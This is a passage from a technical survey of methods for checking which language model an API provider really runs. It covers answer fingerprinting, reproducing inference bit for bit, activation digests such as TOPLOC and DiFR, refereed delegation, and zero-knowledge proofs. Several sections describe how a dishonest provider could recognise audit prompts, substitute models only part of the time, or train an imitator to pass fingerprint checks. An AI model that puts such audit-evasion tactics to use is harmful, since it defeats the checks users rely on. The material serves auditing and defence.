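Each additional query helps less, and even the full set would wrongly flag about 7 of 100 honest endpoints. That estimate was also made under favorable conditions, because both halves came from the same mix of hosts. When the reference came from a different host, a pair from the same model looked more alike than a pair from different models 88 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. The different models were the others in the catalog, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the test would detect a quantized copy. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers aren't direct samples from the distribution.

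*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about obscure facts. Any good model knows the common facts, and on very obscure ones a model's guess changes each time. On some facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models don't share. The auditor has the official endpoint propose questions about such facts, all with numerical answers, and keeps those the endpoint answers consistently under different instructions and settings. On these questions, four reference models repeated their own answers 84 to 93 percent of the time, and other models matched them 44 to 79 percent of the time.

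The auditor then asks the official endpoint the same questions again and counts how often its answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was 1.3 percent of 224 questions. To allow for chance in a sample of this size, the auditor assumes the true rate could be as high as about 4.4 percent, and flags an endpoint only if its number of mismatches would be unlikely at that rate. An endpoint advertised as Sonnet 4.6 therefore fails at about 16 mismatches. Among 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution.

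### Honest endpoints with different settings

Fang and colleagues also tested how added instructions and changed settings affect several methods. They ran five models in six setups each, varying the role prompt, the temperature and whether the model received retrieved documents. The claimed model ran in 30 trials and a substitute in 60.

| Test | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions caught out of 60 |
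|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| Two-sample test | 29 | 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

A test that fails 29 of 30 honest endpoints gives almost no information, even if it catches every substitution. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rival tests, which Fang and colleagues ran themselves. The two-sample test, for example, assumes both sides use the same settings, so it correctly detected a difference, though its flags don't identify the cause.

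A long conversation can also change a model's answers. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) compared models' answers in fresh conversations with their answers several turns into long ones. Gemma-3-27B, asked for a random digit, gave 3 in 94 percent of fresh conversations and 7 in 77 percent of long ones. Random-number tests with thresholds set on fresh conversations flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28 percent of them. The two-sample test rejected all nine models Tian tried, each in at least 55 percent of repetitions.

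In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint several times and ranks the suspect reply among the official ones, much as Zhu and colleagues do with local copies. With only four official replies, one turn is weak evidence, because a substitute can fall in the most suspicious 5 percent at most a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore combines several turns. After four turns, across six pairs of models, it flagged 81 percent of sessions with a substitute and 5.6 percent of honest ones.

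### A mark in the reasoning summary

Services that hide a model's reasoning often show the user a short summary instead. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system that puts a hidden statistical mark in that summary. Unlike the other tests, SUMMARK requires the provider to take part.

For each model, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to pick about 30 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, with limited overlap between models. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favor those tokens, and the provider switches it on only when the model writes summaries. In a 200-token summary written without the add-on, about 60 tokens would come from the chosen set, give or take 6 or 7. If the add-on raises the share to half, about 100 would, which would practically never happen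 by chance. To check a summary, the auditor needs only its text, the claimed model's name and the key.

The experiments covered four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and half of the summaries came from a substitute. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 1 percent, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9 percent of substitutions on mathematics questions, 97.5 percent on general questions and 100 percent on programming questions. The lowest detection rate for any single pair of models was 87.4 percent. SUMMARK also detected 8-bit copies of three of the models more than 90 percent of the time, but detected copies of the smallest model 4 to 45 percent of the time.

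The mark is less reliable when someone tries to defeat it. Rewriting the summaries cut the average detection rate on mathematics to 79 percent. In the worst case, a model that had learned from genuine marked summaries produced imitations that passed 63 percent of the time. Even a genuine mark verifies only the summary, since a provider could use a different model to write the answer. The researchers say that linking the summary to the answer requires something more, such as secure hardware.

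The requirements and costs of the tests differ as much as their error rates:

| Test | What the auditor needs | Replies per audit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Published weights | 100 | 10,000 local replies; no price given |
| *API-TAIL* | Published weights | 200 | $0.007 to $0.155 for the replies, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one GPU |
| Single-token test, Bruckner | A trusted endpoint and fixed questions | 240 | Up to a few cents |
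| KBF, Fang and colleagues | The official endpoint and questions prepared for that model | 105 to 681 questions | Up to $0.67, plus about $1 per model for preparation |
| LINEUP, Tian | The official endpoint and the conversation so far | 4 | About $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| SUMMARK, Zhang and colleagues | A secret key and the provider's participation | 1 summary | An add-on trained for each model; no price given |

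### Providers that recognize a test

All these tests except SUMMARK rely on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. If a provider can tell which requests belong to an audit, it can answer those with the claimed model, and the test will pass even if other customers get a different one. Fixed benchmarks and identity questions are the most vulnerable, since anyone can look them up. Tian found that a simple classifier could identify 98 percent of the prompts from several common families of tests while misclassifying only 1 percent of ordinary requests.

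One way to make a test harder to recognize is to send prompts that look like normal use. Zhu and colleagues take theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT and send each one once. *API-TAIL* does much the same, and LINEUP checks turns of an ordinary conversation. However, Zhu and colleagues say they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

Auditors can also keep changing the questions. Fang and colleagues can generate new ones for each audit, and their test still caught every substitution in four other question formats. But they say the test gives no cryptographic security against a provider that recognizes the questions perfectly.

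Bruckner distinguishes three kinds of cheating provider. The first substitutes another model without looking at the traffic, and the fingerprints are designed to catch it. The second recognizes published test prompts. Bruckner replies that a prompt such as "name a random color" can be reworded and translated without limit, but whether the fingerprint survives rewording has not yet been tested. The third tries to reproduce the claimed model's answers to any simple question. Bruckner argues that this would come close to running the model, which would remove the reason to cheat. That may be too optimistic, since a test samples only a narrow range of behavior, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits.

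### Substituting a small share

A provider that can't recognize a test can still make detection harder by substituting only some of the replies, because the genuine ones make the evidence sparser. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculated how much harder. Suppose that half of a substitute's replies are ones the claimed model would practically never give. If the provider substitutes 10 percent of replies, each reply has a 5 percent chance of being one of these, and the chance of at least one in m requests is 1 − 0.95^m. The auditor needs 59 requests for that chance to reach 95 percent. If the provider substitutes 5 percent, the auditor needs 119. So as long as the substitute gives clear signs, halving the share of substituted replies roughly doubles the number of requests needed.

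If the two models give the same replies and differ only somewhat in how often they give each one, the auditor has to detect a small shift in an average, and halving the share of replies that come from the substitute model quadruples the number of queries needed. In the researchers' experiments with IRIS, their random-number test, 80 queries detected a 30 percent share 85 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These results cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 pairs, many of them closely related models, as too hard to tell apart.

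Fang and colleagues estimated how large a share of requests must go to a substitute model before two rounds of their questions detect it 95 percent of the time. The share was between 15 and 34 percent for cheap substitutes, depending on the pair of models, and between 22 and 55 percent for substitutes of the same class. They replayed stored replies and assumed that the provider decided at random, for each request, whether to use the substitute. The results could differ if the provider chose by topic or by customer.

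A provider that substitutes a small share of requests also saves little, at most 5 percent of its computing cost if it substitutes 5 percent of requests. The substitutes that save the most are often small models that the tests detect easily. The previous release that *API-TAIL* had difficulty detecting is as large as the current one, so switching to it saves little computation. Quantization is an exception because it cuts hardware costs, yet an 8-bit copy is the substitution that Cai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues most often failed to detect, even when it produced every reply.

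## Recomputing the answer with the model's weights

An 8-bit copy of a model writes text so similar to the original's that tests on the answers mostly miss the substitution. The copy's internal numbers still differ from the original's, and a verifier who has the weights can compute what the original's should be. Two runs of the same model often produce different text, even at temperature 0, so the verifier can't just run it again and check for identical output, as with an ordinary program. The verifier has to either reproduce the provider's run exactly or decide how much difference to accept.

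### Why honest runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with three decimal digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which is rounded to 1250. Because each sum is rounded, the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65504 and −65504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first gives −65504, because the format cannot represent −65503, and adding 65504 then gives 0.

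Each output of a matrix multiplication is a long sum of products. GPUs, the chips that run most models, split these sums into parts, and different GPUs split them differently. For one sum whose exact value is 0.002, Badash and colleagues got 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

The same chip can also give different results at different times of day. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits the sums differently depending on the batch size. Thinking Machines found that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers, but a user cannot control how many other people are using the service. In one of the company's experiments, 1,000 runs of a single prompt on a large Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers.

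These errors are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score. If "42" scores 7.5000 and "37" scores 7.4999, a rounding error can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, so everything after it can change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly this happens by running models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. According to a summary of the results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens, and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 percent.

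Comparing two complete answers would therefore flag many honest providers. The verifier can avoid this by using the model to score the provider's finished text, as the rank test and *API-TAIL* do, instead of writing a new answer. If the provider wrote "42" where the verifier's run slightly prefers "37", the two runs disagree at that one position and then continue from the same text.

Recomputing an answer is also faster than generating it, because the model can process all the positions of a finished text at once. *TOPLOC* reports a speedup of up to 100 times. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3 to 5 times is typical in practice.

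### Reproducing every bit

One solution is to make the provider's software always add numbers in the same order. *Vosti* (2026) defines the goal as producing scores that are identical to the last bit on every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state. Its serving system avoids the low-level routines that would change the rounding, and is about as fast as ordinary systems when most of the work is generating answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens in the usual way, then checks them and rolls back any that don't match a reproducible run.

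Thinking Machines wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, but the routines slowed matrix multiplication by about 20 percent, and their results match only on the same type of chip. Every provider would also have to change its software, and a provider that wants to cheat has no reason to do so.

A verifier can instead imitate the provider's chip. Badash and colleagues sent Nvidia's chips chosen numbers to work out the order in which the chips add and when they round. They then used these rules on an ordinary processor (a CPU) to reproduce exactly the results of 4096 by 4096 matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia chips, in three number formats. The provider keeps its normal software and only has to say which GPU it used.

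*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) extended this from single multiplications to a whole language model. Its emulator, which runs entirely on a CPU, predicts every intermediate number in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The emulator reproduces the GPUs' approximations of operations such as exponentials, in one case by looking up the answer in a 4-gigabyte table of all possible inputs. For a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values in the part of the model that compares tokens with each other matched the GPU's. The values in the other main part matched exactly on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S.

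The verifier needs to know several things about the run:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the provider deployed
- how the provider divided the model among chips
- the versions of the software, including any custom routines
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Most of these rarely change, so the provider mainly has to record one extra whole number per step. If it processes new prompts and generates answers in the same step, it must also record the length of each sequence. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests changed results but their content never did, so the provider doesn't need to record what other customers wrote.

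Some routines add numbers in whatever order the chip's cores finish, so recording the setup isn't enough to reproduce their results. Cankaya found such routines only in certain software for models with weights quantized to whole numbers. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which uses 4-bit weights, was the only model in the tests of large models that gave different results each time. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the strongest models. Cankaya argues that supporting these models requires no new kinds of arithmetic, but hasn't built that support.

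Exact matching leaves less room for cheating than any method that accepts small differences. Cankaya considers an agreement between rival countries to limit AI development, in which the party under inspection might hide extra computation in a batch or secret messages in its choice of tokens. With exact matching, the rounding errors act as a signature of the hardware and software, and a misreported batch size can show up in the results.

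Emulation is slow, but the verifier can check a random sample. If a provider misreports 0.1 percent of its records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, however many records the provider has. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server CPUs for the arithmetic alone. Emulating the order of the additions would multiply this by at least ten. For ten times as many texts, each 100,000 tokens long, the arithmetic would take an estimated 275 CPUs, and emulating the order would raise the total to at least 2,750.

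### A digest that tolerates rounding

*TOPLOC*, which the company Prime Intellect published in January 2025, still works when the provider's and verifier's chips round differently. It uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its scores for the next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, that list has 4,096 numbers per token, and storing it for 32 tokens takes 262 kilobytes. The provider sends 258 bytes instead.

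To make the digest, the provider keeps only the 128 largest values, because rounding errors leave these almost unchanged. The errors mostly affect small values, which can come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The provider then encodes the large values without storing their positions. Suppose it kept only two values, 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7. The line y = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider sends the numbers 2 and −1. A verifier who runs the claimed model also finds the largest values at positions 3 and 7, puts those positions into the formula and gets 5 and 13. If another model produced the digest, the formula gives values that don't match the verifier's. For 128 values, the provider replaces the line with a polynomial that has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, and calculates it in whole-number arithmetic to avoid new rounding errors.

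Finally, the verifier compares each recovered value with its own, checking the exponent, which gives the number's rough size, separately from the remaining digits. For 16-bit computation, the check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the digits of the values with matching exponents differ too much on average.

The researchers ran four models on 2,000 prompts, generating 2,048 new tokens for each, and checked every answer against all four models. Each answer passed the check for the model that generated it and failed the other three. The method detected three altered system prompts every time, including one with an instruction to praise tacos. In a separate test on 400 prompts, all answers generated with the claimed model passed, even when the verifier used a different GPU, or one GPU instead of two.

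Even with no errors in 2,000 trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.15 percent. The researchers also chose the limits after measuring the errors in their own experiments, so hardware or software they didn't try could produce errors above those limits.

The results for quantization are more limited. *TOPLOC* reliably detected when a provider computed in 16 bits after promising 32. The digits differed by at least 27,892 units on average, well above the limit of 256. The difference between 8 and 16 bits was much smaller, and the researchers think detecting it may be reliable only if both sides use the same kind of hardware and software. They didn't test whether the method detects compression of the KV cache, which stores intermediate values so the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for every new token.

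A provider can also have a small model write the answer, then run the claimed model once over the finished text to make a correct digest. This costs much less than writing the answer with the claimed model. The digest shows that the claimed model processed the text, which Karvonen and colleagues point out is weaker than showing that the model wrote it.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

To check the generated text, the verifier also needs to know how the provider drew the tokens. Sampling uses random numbers that a program generates from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Karvonen and colleagues use this repeatability in Token-DiFR (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference"), one of two methods in their November 2025 paper.

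Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score, multiplied by the temperature, and choosing the token with the highest total. Suppose again that the model gives "42" a probability of 0.5, "37" 0.3 and "73" 0.2. At temperature 1, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as the scores:

| Token | Score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
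| 37 | −1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 73 | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 |

An honest provider returns "37". A verifier with the weights and the seed gets nearly the same totals, and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. This gap is 0 for "37", but would be 0.29 for "42" and 1.61 for "73". Rounding errors can occasionally cause a small gap when two totals are nearly equal. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest. More than 98 percent of the tokens from honest runs matched the verifier's exactly.

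The researchers tested three models on 2,000 prompts, generating up to 512 tokens for each. The honest runs used two types of GPU, with one or four GPUs at a time. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs varied the most. It shows the smallest tested batch size, in tokens, at which a batch from the altered setup looked more suspicious than an honest batch more than 99.9 percent of the time.

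| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 8-bit KV cache | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| A different seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 tokens | Not detected |

The researchers got these numbers without setting a strict limit on false alarms. When they kept the false-alarm rate below 1 percent, Token-DiFR needed about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights. It could also detect the changed temperature with a few thousand tokens when the verifier had the same hardware and software as the provider.

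The result also depends on which runs the researchers counted as honest. When they ran the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights in another widely used program, Hugging Face's, the gaps were as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache, so they left these runs out of the honest group for their main results. A customer might reasonably accept that program as a way to run the model.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a simpler statistic that needs no seed, the average surprisal of the provider's tokens. A provider running a quantized model could defeat it by lowering the temperature until the average matched the claimed model's. The statistic then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

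Activation-DiFR, the paper's other method, compares the model's internal values, called hidden states. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix, then multiply each hidden state by it to shrink thousands of numbers to a few, for example 8. If two hidden states are far apart, their short versions usually are too. The provider sends its short version, and the verifier computes its own from the weights and measures the distance between them. Each token gives evidence even when both sides would have chosen the same one, which is why so few tokens are enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed half as much data per token as *TOPLOC* to detect an 8-bit KV cache equally well. But like *TOPLOC*, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

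The paper also used Token-DiFR to audit five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. The audit ran at temperature 0, where the random numbers have no effect, so it didn't need a seed. The auditors sent each host 2,000 prompts and collected about half a million tokens. Groq's results were close to those of 16-bit weights, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for arranging the conversation, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A host could pass such an audit by using the right model only for requests at temperature 0. To check ordinary requests, the auditor needs the host to accept the customer's seed and disclose its sampling method.

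### Committing before the challenge

Checking is easier for users if someone else does the heavy computation in advance. In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a platform that connects users with small computing providers does this by training two small networks. The provider runs one on the claimed model's hidden states and returns the resulting vector, about 4 kilobytes, with its answer. The user runs the other on that vector to predict a property of the prompt, such as which words it contains. The networks work well only with hidden states from the claimed model, so a wrong prediction suggests that the provider used a different one.

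A provider could skip the model and search for a vector that gives the right prediction. This worked 99.9 percent of the time against a basic version of the method, so the full version also uses a secret that the provider doesn't know. In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion weights and six smaller substitutes, the check wrongly flagged the right model for an average of 3.49 percent of prompts and accepted a substitute for less than 3 percent. The check took less than 0.01 seconds per prompt. Combining 30 independent prompts would make both errors very rare. But the user has to trust the platform, and *TOPLOC* objects that a provider could sign up as a customer to learn a secret. The vector also depends only on the prompt, so it is no evidence of which model wrote the answer.

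If the provider only has to produce internal values when someone asks, it can answer customers with a cheaper model and run the claimed one for the inspector. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) describes a way to prevent this. For every position in the text, the provider runs a published sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal values as a long list of features with few active at a time, and records the 32 strongest features. It combines the records for all positions into a single hash and sends the hash with the answer. The verifier chooses random positions only after receiving the hash, then asks for their records. Because the hash fixes the records in advance, the provider can't prepare new ones after seeing which positions were chosen.

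The verifier scores the records against reference values from the claimed model. Across three models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, Liu's test rejected all 17 simulated cheaters, including substitutes trained to imitate the claimed model's features. The same 17 all passed a version of SVIP that Liu built for comparison, in which the provider supplied the values on request. With 32 requests in a batch, the extra work added at most 2.1 percent to the running time. None of 112 honest sessions failed, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6 percent.

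The hash doesn't prove that the provider computed the records from this text. A provider could also run both models, send the customer the cheaper model's answer, and commit to the claimed model's records. On Liu's system, this would save only 3 percent of the cost of honest service. Liu makes no claim about a substitute model that someone has completely retrained to pass.

### Two providers and a referee

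A user who can't run the model can pay two providers to run it and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a referee has to find out which provider is wrong without repeating the whole computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation, a method from cryptography, to neural networks, and can also check training.

Suppose provider A returns "42" and provider B returns "37". A model's computation is a fixed series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each provider hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee compares the hashes to find the first operation where they differ. If the providers agree on its inputs but not on its output, the referee gets the inputs, repeats the operation and sees whose output is wrong. If they disagree on an input, the referee can trace it to the weights or to an earlier operation on which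 they agreed. For a longer answer, the referee first finds the step at which the providers diverged. Checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

If at least one provider is honest, the user gets the right answer. If both cheat in the same way, their answers agree and no dispute begins. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false answer. Sun and colleagues object that the method at least doubles the price and that two providers may secretly have the same owner.

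Honest providers must also produce identical results, or the referee would have to punish one of them for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs the additions in the same order on all hardware. Compared with ordinary software, it increased inference time by 58 percent for a 1-billion-weight Llama model on an A100, and by 98 percent for an 8-billion-weight one on an A100 with more memory. On the older T4 chip, the increase for the smaller model was 218 percent. With two providers, the 8-billion-weight model would need about four times the usual computation. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider, while large commercial models use fewer bits per number and many GPUs.

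*TAO* (2025) allows results to differ slightly, and its referee looks for the first operation where the difference is larger than rounding could explain. If the mathematical limit on rounding error is too loose to decide, a committee votes using error sizes measured on real hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) still requires exact equality, arguing that with even one unexplained bit of difference, nobody could distinguish honest disagreement from cheating.

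### Who can hold the weights

All of these methods need someone trustworthy with access to the weights, but that doesn't have to be the user. In *SVIP*, for example, only the platform needs the full model. In *Verde*, the referee needs only the weights used in the disputed operation and a way to confirm that they belong to the promised model.

For a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access to the weights can recompute the answers. The developer can use the same methods to find faults in its own service. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that for weeks prevented its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. A user who doubts the developer itself needs an auditor with access to the weights, or evidence that can be checked without them, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

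The verifier also needs the full prompt. If part of it is missing, such as a secret system prompt, the scores differ and an honest provider can fail the check, as happened to the hosts with the older Llama template. If the provider hands over the full prompt, the verifier can read the customer's conversation.

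## How a zero-knowledge proof shows which model ran

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does most of the extra work. It answers the request, then runs a second, much larger computation to produce the proof. The proof is a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

Anthropic released such a system, FlashProve, as an open-source prototype in November 2026. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes its two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that the committed weights generated the tokens. Inside the second phase, most systems of this kind follow a similar sequence:

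1. The provider runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and records every intermediate value.
2. It commits to the record, so that it cannot change a value later.
3. It proves that the recorded values follow from one another. Random checks cover the matrix products, and lookup tables cover most of the other steps.
4. It takes the random numbers for these checks from a hash function, so that the whole proof fits in one file.
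5. The user checks the file against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

A zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest provider's proof passes. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a stated, tiny probability. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the claim is true. To establish zero knowledge, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces files nobody can tell from real proofs without having access to the weights. Since the simulator can make such files without the weights, reading a real proof can't teach anyone more about them. This doesn't contradict soundness, because the simulator can choose the random numbers for the checks in advance and a real provider can't.

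### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

The equations in a proof must hold exactly, but floating-point results change slightly with the chip and the batch size. The provider therefore replaces the model with a version that computes only with whole numbers. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which multiplies each number by 2^s and rounds down. With s = 10, a weight of 0.137 becomes 140, because 0.137 × 1,024 is 140.288. Multiplying two such numbers applies the scale twice, so the program must divide the result by 1,024 and round again.

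The stand-in in *Sable* stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127, with a separate scale for each column of a weight matrix. Its definition specifies how to round at every step and how to break every tie, so the same input gives the same output on any chip. For example, if two tokens share the highest score at temperature 0, the stand-in outputs the one with the lower number.

The arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. This number system is called a finite field. *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits in 32 bits and makes proving fast. As long as the true results stay small enough, the remainders represent them exactly.

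The provider runs the stand-in over the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass. For a text of 16,384 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the record of this pass contains about 600 billion numbers. They don't fit in the machine's memory, so the program in *Sable* goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recalculates what it could not store.

### A random check of a matrix product

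Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For example, the row (3, 4) and the column (6, 8) give the entry 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     A × B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |             | 43  50 |
```

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C without repeating the multiplication. The verifier draws a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Suppose the verifier draws r = (2, 5), and a dishonest provider has claimed 51 in place of 50:

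| | Honest product | False product |
|---|---|---|
| B × r | (40, 54) | (40, 54) |
| A × (B × r) | (148, 336) | (148, 336) |
| C × r | (148, 336) | (148, 341) |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The correct product passes for every r. The false one passes only if the second number in r is 0, because the error of 1 is then multiplied by 0. If the verifier draws each number from the digits 0 to 9, the chance of this is 1 in 10. No false product has a better chance, because once the other random numbers are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry can cancel the error. Drawing from all p values in *Sable*'s field instead of ten digits would reduce the chance to about 1 in 2 billion, and repeating the check would reduce it further.

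Freivalds's check also takes far less computation than the multiplication it verifies. Multiplying two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications, while checking the result takes about 79 million.

The provider must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (2, 5), it could change the bottom row from (43, 50) to (48, 48). The new row would still give 48 × 2 + 48 × 5 = 336, and the false product would pass.

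Freivalds's verifier needs to read B, but in a language model B is often a matrix of secret weights. Proof systems therefore use related checks that the provider can carry out inside the proof. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, presents ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3. It uses a check that combines all the entries of a matrix with powers of one random number z. For the matrices above, the equation is

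C₁₁ + zC₁₂ + z²C₂₁ + z³C₂₂ = (A₁₁ + z²A₂₁)(B₁₁ + zB₁₂) + (A₁₂ + z²A₂₂)(B₂₁ + zB₂₂).

With z = 2, both sides equal 635. If C₂₂ is 51, the left side is 643. The two sides are polynomials in z of degree at most 3, so when C is wrong they agree for at most three values of z.

The provider could multiply the wrong matrices correctly, so Wang's proof has to establish two more facts for each product. The input A must equal the output of the previous step, which the provider shows by combining both with powers of z and comparing the totals. The hash of B must match the published commitment.

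### Reducing a long sum to one question

Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a verifier check a sum of many terms without adding them up.

Take the entry 50 from the example, which is the sum of two products, 3 × 6 and 4 × 8. Number the terms 0 and 1. The first factors are then the values of 3 + x at x = 0 and x = 1, and the second factors are the values of 6 + 2x. The provider claims that g(0) + g(1) = 50, where

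g(x) = (3 + x)(6 + 2x) = 2x² + 12x + 18.

The provider sends the polynomial 2x² + 12x + 18. The verifier computes its values at 0 and 1, which are 18 and 32, and adds them to get 50. Any polynomial with that total would pass this check, so the verifier also picks a random number, say 5. The polynomial gives 128 there, and the factors give (3 + 5)(6 + 10) = 128.

A provider that claims 51 must send a different polynomial, such as 2x² + 13x + 18. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, but at 5 it gives 133, not 128. Two different polynomials of degree 2 have the same value at two points at most, so a random point almost always exposes the difference.

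For longer sums, the provider writes the number of each term in binary, as n digits that are 0 or 1. The claim becomes

Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = c, summed over all choices of 0 and 1 for the n digits.

Each round handles one digit in the same way, and the verifier then replaces that digit with a random number. After n rounds, the claim about the sum has been reduced to a claim about the value of g at a single random point. If g has degree d in each digit, a false claim passes with a probability of at most n × d / |F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can draw from. For a sum of 5,120 products, n is 13 and d is 2. *Sable* enlarges its number system so that the verifier draws from about 2 × 10³⁷ values, so the probability is at most 26 in 2 × 10³⁷.

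To check a matrix product AB, where A holds numbers from an earlier step and B holds the model's weights, the verifier mixes the rows of A and the columns of B with random multipliers. This reduces a claim about millions of entries to a claim about one sum. At the end of this check, the verifier needs one value from the mixture of A and one from the mixture of B. The value from A becomes the next claim to check, and *Sable* repeats the process from the answer back to the prompt. The value from B has to come from the committed weights.

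An ordinary hash doesn't work for this last step, because a user can check it only by reading the whole file. Instead, the provider encodes the weights in a longer, redundant form and publishes a hash of the result that lets it reveal single entries. This encoding spreads each weight over many entries, so if the provider reported a false value, its answers to the verifier's questions about random entries would almost certainly contradict the hash. Each proof in *Sable* reveals entries at 153 random places for every column of weights. These entries are plain numbers calculated from the weights, so enough of the system's proofs would give away a closed model.

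A zero-knowledge system mixes random numbers into the code so that the revealed entries carry no information about the weights. As a result, a commitment may support only a limited number of proofs. According to *Sable*, FlashProve's commitment covers at most 688,127 batches of requests, after which the provider needs a new one. Song designed the commitment in FlashProve-Next to support any number of proofs.

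### Lookup tables for the other steps

Some steps of a model aren't sums or products. The formula that turns scores into probabilities uses exponentials, and other steps take square roots or divide. For many of these the provider uses a published table of inputs and rounded outputs. In units of 1/1,024, for instance, a table for e^(−x) starts like this:

| x | Table entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
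| 1 | 377 |
| 2 | 139 |
| 3 | 51 |

The provider has to prove that each pair of input and output in its record appears in the table. It first turns each pair into one number by multiplying the output by a random number and adding the input. A method called LogUp then compares two sums of fractions. If the provider looked up the numbers a₁ to a_N, and m(v) is how often it says it used table entry v, the two sums must agree:

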